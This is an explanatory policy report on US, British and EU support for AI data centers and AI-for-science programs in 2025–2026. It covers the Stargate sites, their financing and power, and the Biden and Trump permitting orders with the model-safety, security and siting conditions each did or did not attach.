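# Government-backed AI infrastructure and AI-for-science programs in the United States, Britain and the European Union, 2025–2026

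## What governments offered AI developers, and what counts as a safety condition

From January 2025, the United States, Britain and the European Union backed the building of artificial intelligence by endorsing private data centers, shortening environmental reviews, opening government land, looking for electricity, buying computers and paying scientists to work with AI. They had spent much of the previous two years discussing the technology's risks. The newer stance, the opportunity agenda, treats the economic, scientific and strategic benefits of AI as a government's first concern. Its best-known American examples are Stargate, a private data-center venture that President Trump announced at the White House, and the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that applies AI to science. American officials now write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI" because Trump signed an order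 on September 29, 2026 replacing the official term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term covers the same systems and does not imply that they exceed human ability.

### Why frontier AI needs data centers, chips and power

A frontier model is an AI model whose performance is at or near the best of its time. Developers train a model with a program that processes an enormous amount of text and other data and, after each batch, adjusts the billions of numbers (the model's "weights") that determine the model's output. Each adjustment takes a great deal of arithmetic, and answering users' questions after training takes additional arithmetic. The capacity to do this arithmetic is called compute. The compute used for frontier models grows about fivefold a year, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks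 the industry. A 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to repeat the training of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

Developers can train a model in months by splitting the work among many thousands of chips. The chips constantly exchange results, so engineers pack them close together. One standard Nvidia cabinet, a little over two meters tall, holds 72 processors and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data center. Air can't carry off that much heat, so operators run liquid through metal plates fixed to the chips. Companies build where they can get the power, even far from users, because sending an answer takes far less time than generating it.

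The size of a site is commonly measured in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. One gigawatt running continuously for a year comes to 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. The average American home bought 10,791 kilowatt-hours in 2022, according to *How much electricity does an American home use?* from the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA), so a gigawatt matches the use of roughly 810,000 homes. Real sites idle and stop for maintenance, however. Epoch AI, which estimates the size of large data centers from satellite images and permits, puts their average draw at 60–80% of capacity, which lowers the figure to 490,000–650,000 homes. A gigawatt running all year would be about 0.2% of the 4.20 trillion kilowatt-hours Americans used in 2025, according to the EIA's *Use of electricity*, but for a local grid it is like adding a second Seattle.

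Announcements often don't say whether a power figure covers the whole facility or only its computing equipment. Power for the whole facility includes cooling and other overhead and is 20–50% higher, so two press releases about the same building can give figures that differ by a third. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, had 824 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment in Epoch AI's late-2026 figures, which implies about 1,000 to 1,200 MW for the whole facility.

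Analysts convert a site's power into computing capacity, which they measure in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100 processor, so newer chips count for more than one. Abilene has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, or some 1.2 million per gigawatt of computing equipment. The site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has under 0.8 million per gigawatt of computing equipment because it uses different chips. Power is therefore a decent but loose guide to compute. It is also a guide to capital cost, which Epoch AI (2025) put at a typical $29 billion per gigawatt of whole-facility power, with computing equipment the largest part.

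The leading AI site had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024. By late 2026 the largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 1.475 million. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of such machines, found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months, and that private machines had outpaced those of governments and universities. A government that wants its own scientists near the frontier is therefore trying to catch up with systems that are growing faster than its own. At a doubling every nine months, the leading systems grow about two and a half times during a one-year delay in opening a site. Opening sooner is worth billions to a developer, and a government can often make that possible at little expense.

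### What a government can give

Governments can endorse a project while spending almost nothing. A president or minister appears beside the company's executives, which shows lenders, suppliers and local officials that the project has political support. Issuing permits faster takes some staff time, and a shorter review may miss some harms. In the United States, efforts to speed up permits mainly target the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to review the environmental effects of their actions, including many permits and leases. Leasing public land to a developer is a larger commitment. The site often has transmission lines nearby, and the government may charge full rent.

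Help with power is harder to price. Officials can order an old power station to stay open. They can also speed up grid interconnection, in which engineers study a large electricity user or power plant and connect it to the transmission grid. Other electricity customers may pay a lot for this help even when the treasury pays nothing.

Credit and tax relief involve public money directly. A loan guarantee costs nothing unless the borrower fails, whereas a tax exemption costs revenue every year. In his July 2025 permitting order, Trump told the Commerce Department to launch financial support that could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements (promises to buy what a project produces), according to the White House text. Public computers cost more, since the state buys the machine, runs it and gives researchers or firms time on it. Research grants rank as the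 most costly, since they pay for staff and experiments and leave the state with neither a repayment nor a machine. This ranking is rough, because one large tax exemption can cost more than many grants.

"State-backed" often does not mean "state-funded". The clearest case is Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed on January 14, 2025 and the Federal Register published as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). The order offered companies federal land for frontier data centers, but under its terms they "must finance the cost" of the infrastructure. They also had to pay fair market value for the land and cover the cost of the agencies' work on environmental reviews. A project could therefore be on federal land without receiving any subsidy, so its size is a poor measure of what the government contributed. The better measure is additionality,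 the extent to which public support causes something that would not have happened without it.

### Three kinds of condition

A government that supports AI developers can attach conditions to that support. "Safety" describes these conditions only loosely, and they differ greatly in what they protect.

A model-safety condition concerns the AI model's own behavior or dangerous capabilities. For example, a hypothetical condition would let a developer use a public site only if a government institute first tests each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

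A security condition protects chips, data, models or facilities from theft, intrusion or foreign access. An example would be a requirement that an operator keep model weights on machines that no outside contractor can reach.

A siting condition concerns energy, water, labor, local taxes or electricity bills. For instance, a state might make a data center pay for its own substation.

Meeting one kind of condition does not meet the others. A data center could be secure against intruders and cover all its costs while its chips trained a model that nobody outside the company had examined. Order 14141 asked for all three kinds: an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to facilitate evaluations of the models at the site, adherence to security standards, and enough new clean power to match the data center's use.

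Two complications recur in practice. First, developers do plenty of safety work that no condition requires. If a developer voluntarily lets a government laboratory test its model, and would keep its land and permits if it stopped, the test may be useful but the support does not depend on it. A condition's force depends on what the recipient would lose by refusing. Second, the party that signs a lease may not be the one that trains the model. Oracle owns the Abilene data center and OpenAI uses it, and Epoch AI notes that outsiders often cannot be certain who is using the compute inside a finished building. A siting condition can work by binding the landlord, but a model-safety condition has to reach the tenant, which is why order 14141 was written to cover models that anyone developed, ran or stored at the site.

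### What existed before 2025

Public support for AI computing did not start with the opportunity agenda. It was smaller, and it went mostly to researchers.

The main US program was the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal funder of basic research, launched a pilot version on January 24, 2024, under an order President Biden signed in October 2023. The pilot gave American researchers and teachers access to computers, datasets, models and training. According to NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*, ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and foundations took part, among them Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Private firms contributed resources to the program, so some of the help went from industry to government. NSF expected to support only 25 to 50 projects at first, Axios (2024) reported.

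The pilot's first research priorities included "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", alongside health care and environmental and infrastructure sustainability. This priority let researchers get computer time to study safety, but it did not impose a safety requirement on everyone who received computer time.

Europe had more hardware. In 2018 the EU created the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) to buy and run supercomputers. EuroHPC JU (2024) reported that it had procured nine machines by July 2024, and that three of them, in Finland, Italy and Spain, ranked among the ten most powerful in the world. Scientists, public bodies and companies could apply for time on them. On July 9, 2024, an amendment to EuroHPC's founding regulation came into force and added AI factories to its tasks. These are centers built around an AI supercomputer, with services for start-ups, smaller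 firms, industry and universities that want to train models. The EU therefore had the legal basis for AI factories before 2025, and mainly the scale changed afterwards.

### January to July 2025

The main documents of the new stance appeared within about six months. Britain launched its *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, with 50 actions for government, in January 2025, according to a later progress report of the same name by DSIT, the British technology ministry. Biden's order on federal land came in the same month. On January 20 Trump revoked Biden's broader AI order of October 2023, which led to the NAIRR pilot; the date is in the legal notes to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, a copy of the US Code's chapter on AI. Three days later Trump signed an order that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI and gave officials 180 days to produce a plan, according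 to the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*.

The European Commission followed on April 9 with the AI Continent Action Plan. The plan built on the AI factories by adding AI gigafactories, much larger centers meant for training frontier models. A gigafactory would have more than 100,000 advanced chips, compared with 25,000 in the largest AI factory (Council of the EU, 2025).

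The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. On the same day, Trump signed the permitting order, which also revoked order 14141 and its three kinds of lease term. The plan is a list of recommendations to federal agencies and, as the law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out, binds nobody. It also cannot appropriate money, because only Congress can.

The infrastructure part of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in full, mostly covers the cheaper kinds of government backing. It recommends new "categorical exclusions" under NEPA, which let agencies approve certain classes of action without a full review because those actions normally do little environmental harm. It also proposes wider use of FAST-41, a federal fast track for large projects, and a possible nationwide permit under the Clean Water Act for data-center construction. Agencies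 with a lot of land are to identify sites suited to large-scale development. On electricity, the plan calls for keeping existing power stations from closing early, getting more out of existing transmission lines, and connecting new sources that can run on demand, including geothermal and nuclear plants.

According to the plan's science section, AI can already predict protein structures and propose new materials, but its predictions are of little use until somebody tests them, which is slow manual work. The plan therefore recommends investment in automated laboratories that scientists can operate over the internet, and long-term agreements with research organizations built around a single technical goal. To address a shortage of data, it would require federally funded researchers to disclose non-sensitive datasets that AI models use in their work, and would have NSF and the Energy Department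 set up secure computers for restricted federal data. It also proposes sequencing the genomes of living things on federal land to train future scientific foundation models, which are large AI models trained on scientific data and adaptable to many research tasks. The plan keeps NAIRR and recommends building a "lean and sustainable" operation that reaches more researchers.

The plan warns that the strongest models may soon help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, to evaluate these models "in partnership with" developers, but no permit, lease or grant in the plan depends on the results. The conditions attached to infrastructure are about security and require builders to keep foreign adversaries' technology out of American data centers and the power and telecommunications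 systems that serve them. For chip factories with federal subsidies, the plan asks officials to remove "extraneous" requirements.

Its firmest requirement for recipients of public money falls outside all three categories. Every institution with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen both the sequences and the customers, and the government would enforce this rather than rely on a signed promise. The requirement guards against one of the dangers that CAISI is supposed to test for, a model that helps someone build a pathogen, but it restricts DNA purchases and sets no conditions on the model or its developer.

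The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* found that agencies had made progress on more than half of the plan's 103 recommendations, but that tangible delivery in infrastructure and energy was still under way.

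## Stargate: the White House announcement and the sites built since

On January 21, 2025, the first full day of his second term, President Trump introduced three executives at the White House: Sam Altman of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT; Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank; and Larry Ellison of the American software and cloud company Oracle. Trump announced that they were forming a new American company called Stargate, which would invest at least $500 billion in AI infrastructure and create more than 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately", according to the official transcript, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025).

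The partners published the details the same day in OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025). Stargate intended to spend the $500 billion over four years, all of it on infrastructure for OpenAI, and to begin deploying $100 billion immediately. The first equity investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, with Son as chairman. The technology partners were Oracle, OpenAI, Microsoft and the chip designers Nvidia and Arm.

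Trump said his figure would be reached almost immediately, while the partners wrote of "hundreds of thousands" of jobs without giving a date, and neither separated temporary construction work from permanent jobs. The construction workforce at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, peaked at over 6,400, according to gentic.news, a small AI news site. If all seven American sites announced by early 2026 had reached that peak at once, they would have employed about 45,000 builders. Larger sites may need more, and suppliers hire people too, so the total could eventually pass 100,000, but it could not have done so almost immediately because nobody began clearing land at a second site until August 2025.

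### What the government contributed

Trump offered his endorsement, help "through emergency declarations", and a promise that the companies could easily build power plants beside their data centers, but no federal money. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI described the initial $100 billion as private capital. A reporter asked Trump whether he would rescind President Biden's week-old order opening federal land to data centers. Trump said he wouldn't and that the order sounded like something he would like, but he revoked it six months later.

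Ellison said the project would have been impossible without Trump, Altman made a similar remark, and Son told Trump, "We wouldn't have decided to do this" without his election victory. The Abilene site, at least, can't have depended on that victory. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* uses satellite images to show that builders began clearing land there in May 2024, more than five months before the election. Ellison himself told the White House audience that the first data centers were already under construction. The Stargate name also predated the election. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, noted on the day of the announcement that The Information had reported in March 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100 billion data-center project with a supercomputer called Stargate.

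Politics probably affected the headline number. Son said at the lectern that he had visited Trump in December and promised to invest $100 billion. Trump had urged him to make it $200 billion, and Son had now come back with $500 billion. But Son presented the $500 billion as a goal, and nobody was obliged to spend it.

The ceremony's effect on the later sites is harder to judge. Work on all of them started afterward, so it could have helped, perhaps by reassuring lenders or local officials. Still, other companies built on a similar scale outside Stargate. By late 2026 SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had 1,246 MW of computing equipment and the Amazon site that Anthropic uses in Indiana had 1,037 MW, both ahead of Abilene's 824 MW in Epoch AI's ranking. The federal government also didn't control every permit that mattered. According to *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*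 (Thomas, 2026), it was the state that approved 2,582 MW of gas engines for the second Stargate campus in November 2026. The White House event therefore seems to have made little difference, with no effect on Abilene's start and an unproven effect on the later sites.

### Who pays for a Stargate site

Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, immediately attacked Stargate's finances, writing that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured". Fortune noted that SoftBank had recently held about $30 billion in cash, far less than the $100 billion promised. Trump dismissed the criticism as personal, saying of Musk, "He hates one of the people" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *President Trump shrugs off Elon Musk's criticism of $500 billion Stargate plan*).

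A company can get $100 billion of data centers built without having $100 billion in the bank, although Musk had a point about SoftBank's cash. Most large buildings, including those at Abilene, are financed with borrowed money and long leases. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists six firms behind the Abilene site. Lancium supplies the campus. Crusoe, the developer, puts up the buildings with financing from the investment firms Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure. Oracle leases the buildings for 15 years, according to gentic.news, fills them with its own Nvidia chips, and sells the use of those chips to OpenAI.

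A developer has to spend billions of dollars before it collects any rent. It can borrow because a large company has signed the lease, so lenders can expect to be repaid from fairly predictable rent. Oracle can justify buying the chips, the most expensive part of the site, because OpenAI has promised to pay for using them. OpenAI must get that money from its customers and investors. If it paid less than promised, Oracle would still owe rent on the buildings and would be left with chips that lose value as newer ones appear.

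Oracle's exposure extends well beyond Abilene. It agreed to provide OpenAI with 4.5 GW of capacity in a deal worth over $300 billion, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture*. In September 2025, OpenAI announced three more sites with Oracle, which Oracle would finance, according to a New York Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to build five more Stargate data centers in the US* (2025).

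In practice, Stargate is now a label for data centers that other companies build and OpenAI uses. The new company that Trump announced has little visible role in these arrangements. Oracle owns or will own the chips at five of the seven sites, and SoftBank those at the other two, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). By April 2026, in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI was using the name for its own "long-term effort" to obtain compute and warning that financing models and partnership structures "may evolve". It has also used the name abroad, as in Stargate UK.

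### Slow start, then seven sites

The venture moved slowly for most of 2025. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that SoftBank and OpenAI had yet to complete a single data-center deal under it, and had cut their near-term goal to one small site by the end of the year, probably in Ohio. Work in Abilene went ahead because Oracle and Crusoe were already developing the site. Epoch AI estimates that the first building there was fully running around the end of September and the second in late December. The buildings and equipment in operation at the end of the year had cost about $7.8 billion. That figure excludes spending on unfinished buildings, but it is far below $100 billion.

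In September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more Stargate sites, which brought planned capacity close to 7 GW and planned investment to $400 billion, according to Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate* (2025). A site in Saline Township, Michigan, later brought the total to seven.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands Stargate With Five New Data Centers Across the US* reported that September that Oracle intended to enlarge Abilene by 600 MW. Epoch AI describes the same plan as growth from 1.2 to 2.1 GW of whole-facility power, which is compatible with the first figure if the 600 MW counted only computing equipment. OpenAI dropped the expansion in March 2026 and decided to put the capacity at other locations. Microsoft took up the adjacent 900 MW site with Crusoe, so there was clearly still demand for the land and power.

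Stargate's Abilene site had 0.3 GW of operating capacity in April 2026, according to the corrected version of Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). The first version, dated April 17, put operating capacity at 0.6 GW for the whole facility. Satellite images from March had shown four buildings that looked finished, but a building can look finished from orbit weeks before its chips are running. On April 22, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which matched the computing equipment in two buildings. Epoch AI then cut its estimate to 0.3 GW, moved the expected date of the last two buildings from July to November, and recorded the change in its *Changelog*. The corrected report still has a leftover sentence that counts four buildings as operational.

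Epoch AI estimates that the third and fourth buildings at Abilene were running by late May. On September 10 an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW of capacity. Epoch AI counts all eight as running from November 1, at 824 MW of computing equipment, or about 1.2 GW for the whole facility. The evidence is weaker for the last two buildings because Oracle gave no date for them, and Epoch AI inferred one from how long an earlier building had taken to get from the same stage to operation. At the White House, Ellison had said that ten buildings were under way and that there would eventually be 20.

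The table covers all seven sites. It draws on Epoch AI's April report and its profiles *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* and *OpenAI Stargate Michigan*, which Epoch AI last updated between May and July 2026.

| Site | Chip owner | Work began | Computing equipment running | Computing equipment planned | Whole facility planned | Expected completion |
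|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | May 2024 | 824 MW | 824 MW | 1.2 GW | Estimated complete, November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Oracle | August 2025 | 0 | 1,400 MW | 2.0 GW | November 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | SoftBank | September 2025 | 0 | 857 MW | 1.2 GW | End of 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Oracle | October 2025 | 0 | 1,750 MW | 2.2 GW | End of 2028 |
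| Saline Township, Michigan | Oracle | December 2025 | 0 | 988 MW | 1.4 GW | End of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Oracle | January 2026 | 0 | 902 MW | 1.3 GW | End of 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | Late 2025 | 0 | No estimate | Under 0.3 GW | Unknown |

Excluding Lordstown, the sites have about 6,700 MW of planned computing equipment, and Abilene's 824 MW is 12% of that. Epoch AI's projected capital costs for these six sites total roughly $255 billion, including $31 billion for the capacity now running. That total is about half of the $500 billion Trump announced. The gap would narrow if the partners' figure included more than buildings and a first set of chips, or sites that Epoch AI doesn't count here. One such site is a 10 GW campus in Ohio that OpenAI leased in August 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*).

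The sites without running equipment are at different stages. In Shackelford County, five buildings had roofs by September 4, 2026, and workers appeared to be installing cooling at three of them, according to Epoch AI's satellite review. Epoch AI expects the first to run in August 2027. Two buildings in Wisconsin were about half roofed in July. According to Texas filings, the first building in Milam County was due to be handed over by October, but chips start running only after handover. At Lordstown, where SoftBank and the manufacturer Foxconn run a plant for AI servers, Epoch AI saw some cleared land in April but no large data center under construction.

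OpenAI measures progress by the capacity it has secured. In April 2026 it wrote that it had committed in January 2025 to "securing" 10 GW in the United States by 2029 and had already passed that mark. Securing capacity is much easier than running it, and when OpenAI declared the target met, Abilene was operating at around 0.3 GW. The partners' January 2025 statement gave no target in gigawatts, only one in dollars, $500 billion in four years. That period ends in January 2029, only weeks after most of the completion dates in the table.

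Local politics could push those dates back, since a president's endorsement has little force where a township or governor controls the permits. Lordstown has banned future data centers, and residents of Saline Township have fought the Michigan site. After candidates who favor restrictions won in the November 2026 elections, OpenAI discussed revising the capacity it expects in 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

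### The dispute over a federal backstop

By the autumn of 2025, OpenAI wanted financial support from the federal government as well as permits and power. On October 27, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lehane asked the administration to work toward extending the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit to cover AI data centers, the makers of AI servers and grid equipment such as transformers. The credit lets companies that build chip factories take 35% of their investment off their federal tax bill. At that rate, Abilene's $31.2 billion would earn a credit of about $10.9 billion if every dollar qualified. Lehane also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees to expand the industries that supply the data centers.

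On November 5, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps government to help finance its chips, and spoke of a federal "backstop". Such a backstop is a loan guarantee, which leads lenders to charge less interest and lend a larger share of the cost. At a site like Abilene, where the developer, its lenders and Oracle all depend on OpenAI's ability to pay, a guarantee of OpenAI's obligations would have protected them too.

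Friar wrote on LinkedIn the same night that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word "backstop" had muddied the point. On November 6, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He said the country had at least five major frontier developers, and if one failed, others would take its place. He added that the administration wanted to make permitting and power generation easier. Altman wrote the same day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad business decisions. He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States.

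The exchange left some forms of federal support open. Sacks ruled out rescuing a failed company, which is different from guaranteeing a loan at the outset or offering a tax credit that a healthy company can claim. Trump's permitting order of July 2025 had already allowed for both loan guarantees and tax incentives. Altman's denial was also narrow, since OpenAI's request for the tax credit still stood. The dispute did show that the administration was happy to help OpenAI build faster but did not want to be seen guaranteeing its debts.

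### What the partners had to accept

The White House endorsed Stargate without attaching any model-safety conditions. Neither Trump nor the executives mentioned testing models, limiting their dangerous capabilities or giving a government laboratory access to them. Nobody used the word "safety" about AI, although Son predicted that AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level ability) would come "very, very soon", followed by superintelligence. Ellison talked about health records and a cancer vaccine designed for each patient, and Altman about curing diseases. In their written statement, the partners promised to develop AGI "for the benefit of all of humanity" but made no specific safety commitment.

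Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted in its account of the Stargate announcement that Trump had revoked Biden's 2023 order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI within hours of taking office. Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, saw short-term gain and long-term pain in the new approach. He argued in a Bloomberg report, republished by Government Technology (2025), that there had been good reason for guardrails that steered companies away from unsafe products.

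The endorsement also gave the government little power to impose conditions. The companies signed no federal lease and took no federal grant at the ceremony, so the government had nothing to withhold later except its goodwill. Biden's order could have required evaluations of models trained on federal land, but the Abilene project didn't need federal land. The administration could have asked for a public promise in return for the president's appearance, and the companies might well have given one, though it would have been hard to enforce.

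The announcement also included no security conditions, such as a standard for protecting model weights or chips, even though the partners presented Stargate as "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies".

The companies voluntarily took some measures that may matter a good deal to the sites' neighbors, though federal support did not depend on them. OpenAI reports that Abilene's cooling system recirculates its water, so that after an initial fill of about two Olympic swimming pools per building, the whole system uses about as much water in a year as four households. Epoch AI reports that at least six of the seven sites have this kind of closed-loop cooling, and thinks it probably saves time by easing public concern but raises costs. In Wisconsin, OpenAI, Oracle and the developer Vantage donated to a local education foundation.

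OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, which it described in April 2026 as its smartest model yet, at Abilene. The White House had endorsed Stargate in January 2025 without setting a model-safety condition, so the endorsement did not require any testing OpenAI did on that model.

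## Federal permits and land: the orders of January and July 2025

Stargate's Abilene campus didn't need federal land, but President Biden hoped that companies would build later AI data centers on it. His Executive Order 14141 of January 14, 2025, set the terms for leasing federal sites to developers. President Trump replaced it on July 23 with Executive Order 14318, which offers faster federal permits on both private and public land and requires very little of developers in return.

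Neither president controlled most of the approvals a data center needs. A developer on private land deals mainly with a county, a state and an electric utility. Review under NEPA begins only when a federal agency has a decision to make, such as whether to grant a permit, lease land or pay for a large part of a project. The quickest route is a categorical exclusion. If none fits, the agency can write an environmental assessment, a fairly short study that may end in a finding of no significant impact. If it expects significant harm, it must write a full environmental impact statement. In 2023 Congress gave agencies one year for an assessment and two for an impact statement, though agencies can extend both deadlines. NEPA governs only the procedure, so an agency that has studied the harm may still approve the project. Opponents can sue over gaps in the study, and the delay may hurt a developer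 more than the court's ruling.

### Biden's terms for federal land

Order 14141, as the Federal Register printed it, told the Defense and Energy departments to each find at least three suitable sites, if possible, by the end of February 2025. Companies would compete for the sites, and the departments would name the winners by June 30. Biden wanted agencies to issue all construction permits by the end of 2025. He wanted the winners to start building by January 1, 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027. That left two years for construction, about six months less than Abilene took.

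When choosing who would lease a site, the departments had to weigh each applicant's plans to pay prevailing wages, hire registered apprentices and sign a project labor agreement, a contract with unions that fixes pay and conditions before hiring starts. But the order listed no labor terms for the winner's lease. It treated plans to protect other customers from higher electricity and water bills the same way.

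The lease had to require anyone who owned or operated a frontier data center on the site to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute "to facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on the models there. The evaluations would assess "the national-security or other significant risks of those models". Another term would require tenants to work with the government on recurring assessments of the models' implications for national security, and to sell the government access to the models for national-security uses.

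These terms would have required testing, but the order attached no consequences to the results. A model did not have to reach any score, and the institute gained no power to block a release or end a lease. The departments could have written such powers into a lease. They could also have left out the evaluation term, because Biden required the lease terms only as far as the departments found them consistent with their legal authority and the public interest.

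Tenants had to follow cyber, supply-chain and physical security standards that covered model weights as well as buildings and equipment. They had to report who was investing in the site and in the models running there, and the departments could make them limit any investor's or partner's role on national-security grounds. Biden also told the Defense Department to write regulations, with penalties, to protect the computing hardware on its land.

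The clean-power term was probably the most expensive. Tenants had to buy enough power from new clean plants to match the data center's electricity use hour by hour, and those plants had to be able to deliver power to the site. A company that matches its use only over a year can buy enough solar power to cover the total and still run on gas at night. With hourly matching, it must also pay for storage or for a source that runs after dark, such as nuclear or geothermal. Gas plants counted as clean if they captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide and stored it permanently.

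Tenants would pay for any new transmission lines and for the eventual removal of their buildings, on top of the rent and the cost of reviews. They would have to plan to offer spare compute to start-ups. Where feasible, they would also have to use some advanced chips made in the United States or work toward qualifying such chips for their data centers.

These terms might not have constrained frontier developers much, since they could build on private land. Heatmap, an energy and climate news site, reported in *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) that fewer than 1% of proposed data centers were on federal land by November 2026. It also reported that conservation groups had found only 17 applications for land run by the Bureau of Land Management among more than 2,800 planned data centers. The promise of quick permits might have attracted more developers, but nobody can know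 because Trump revoked the order five months before the target date for starting construction.

### Trump's order and its "Qualifying Projects"

Trump's order applies to "Qualifying Projects". The definition, in the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), starts with the "Data Center Project", a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new electrical load for AI work. Such a project qualifies in any of four ways:

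- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million;
- it adds more than 100 MW of load;
- it protects national security;
- the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

A data center must exceed 100 MW to count as a Data Center Project, so it automatically meets the load test. The other ways to qualify matter mostly for projects that supply data centers, which the order also covers, including chip factories, pipelines, transmission lines and power equipment. A $500 million transformer factory would qualify even if it used little electricity. Read literally, the order would exclude a 60 MW data center even if a secretary supported it.

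The 100 MW threshold is low for frontier AI, since the whole Abilene facility uses about 12 times as much. Trump did not specify whether the threshold applies to a whole facility or only its computing equipment, which could determine whether a site near 100 MW qualifies. The order lists gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and any other power source that can run on demand, but not wind or solar.

**Money.** Trump set no amount and no deadline for the Commerce Department's financial support, which also depends on money from Congress.

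**NEPA.** Agencies had ten days to list existing categorical exclusions that could help, and the White House's Council on Environmental Quality was to coordinate new ones. Federal loans, grants and tax incentives don't trigger NEPA if the agency has little control over how the recipient uses them. Trump told agencies to presume they have little control whenever federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost.

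**FAST-41**, a federal fast track that Congress created in 2015, works by scheduling permit reviews and waives no permits. The head of the federal permitting council can first list a Qualifying Project as a "transparency project", with its review schedule on a public website. If it then becomes a "covered project", the agencies involved must agree on a joint timetable and explain missed dates. AI and data-storage projects were already eligible, according to the law firm White & Case's reading of the order, *Trump administration issues executive order to streamline data center development*. Trump extended the fast track to the energy projects and component factories that support them.

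**Air, water and species.** The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to change any air, water, cleanup or toxic-substance regulations that affected these projects, and to find contaminated land that developers could reuse. The Army had 180 days to decide whether data centers needed their own nationwide permit, which approves a type of work in advance. For endangered species, officials would consult once on ten years of common construction work instead of separately for each project.

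The Interior and Energy departments would offer sites on federal land after consulting industry, and the Defense Department would competitively lease land on military bases when it saw a need.

The new order contains no term on model evaluation or the security of model weights. It also drops Biden's terms on clean power, investors, American chips and spare compute, along with the labor criteria and the rule that tenants bear every cost. Agencies can still write any of these into a lease, but are no longer instructed to. Military leases remain "subject to security and force protection considerations", but that phrase refers to protecting bases, not AI models.

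Trump kept much more of Biden's plan for speeding up permits. Biden had already called for categorical exclusions, nationwide water permits and the use of FAST-41, though mainly for federal sites. Trump extended these tools to private land and added the financial initiative, the 50% presumption and the instruction to rewrite EPA rules.

### One 500-megawatt project under both orders

Suppose a developer plans a data center with 500 MW of total facility power and its own gas turbines, on a site crossed by a stream. At Epoch AI's typical cost per gigawatt, the data center would cost about $14.5 billion.

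| Approval | Who decides | Biden's order | Trump's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning, on private land | City or county only | No change | No change |
| Air permit for the turbines | Usually the state, applying federal standards | EPA advises states and developers on federal sites | EPA changes its rules for any site |
| Work in the stream | Army Corps of Engineers, if federal law protects the stream | Priority for federal sites; Corps lists usable nationwide permits | Corps considers a nationwide permit for these projects |
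| Endangered-species consultation | Federal wildlife agencies, alongside another federal decision | 90-day target on federal sites | One consultation on ten years of common work |
| NEPA review | Federal agency granting the permit, lease or money | General study of AI data centers, then a site review | More exclusions; minority funding presumed exempt |
| Lease, on federal land | Department that manages the land | Competition, then ten sets of lease terms | No list of required terms |

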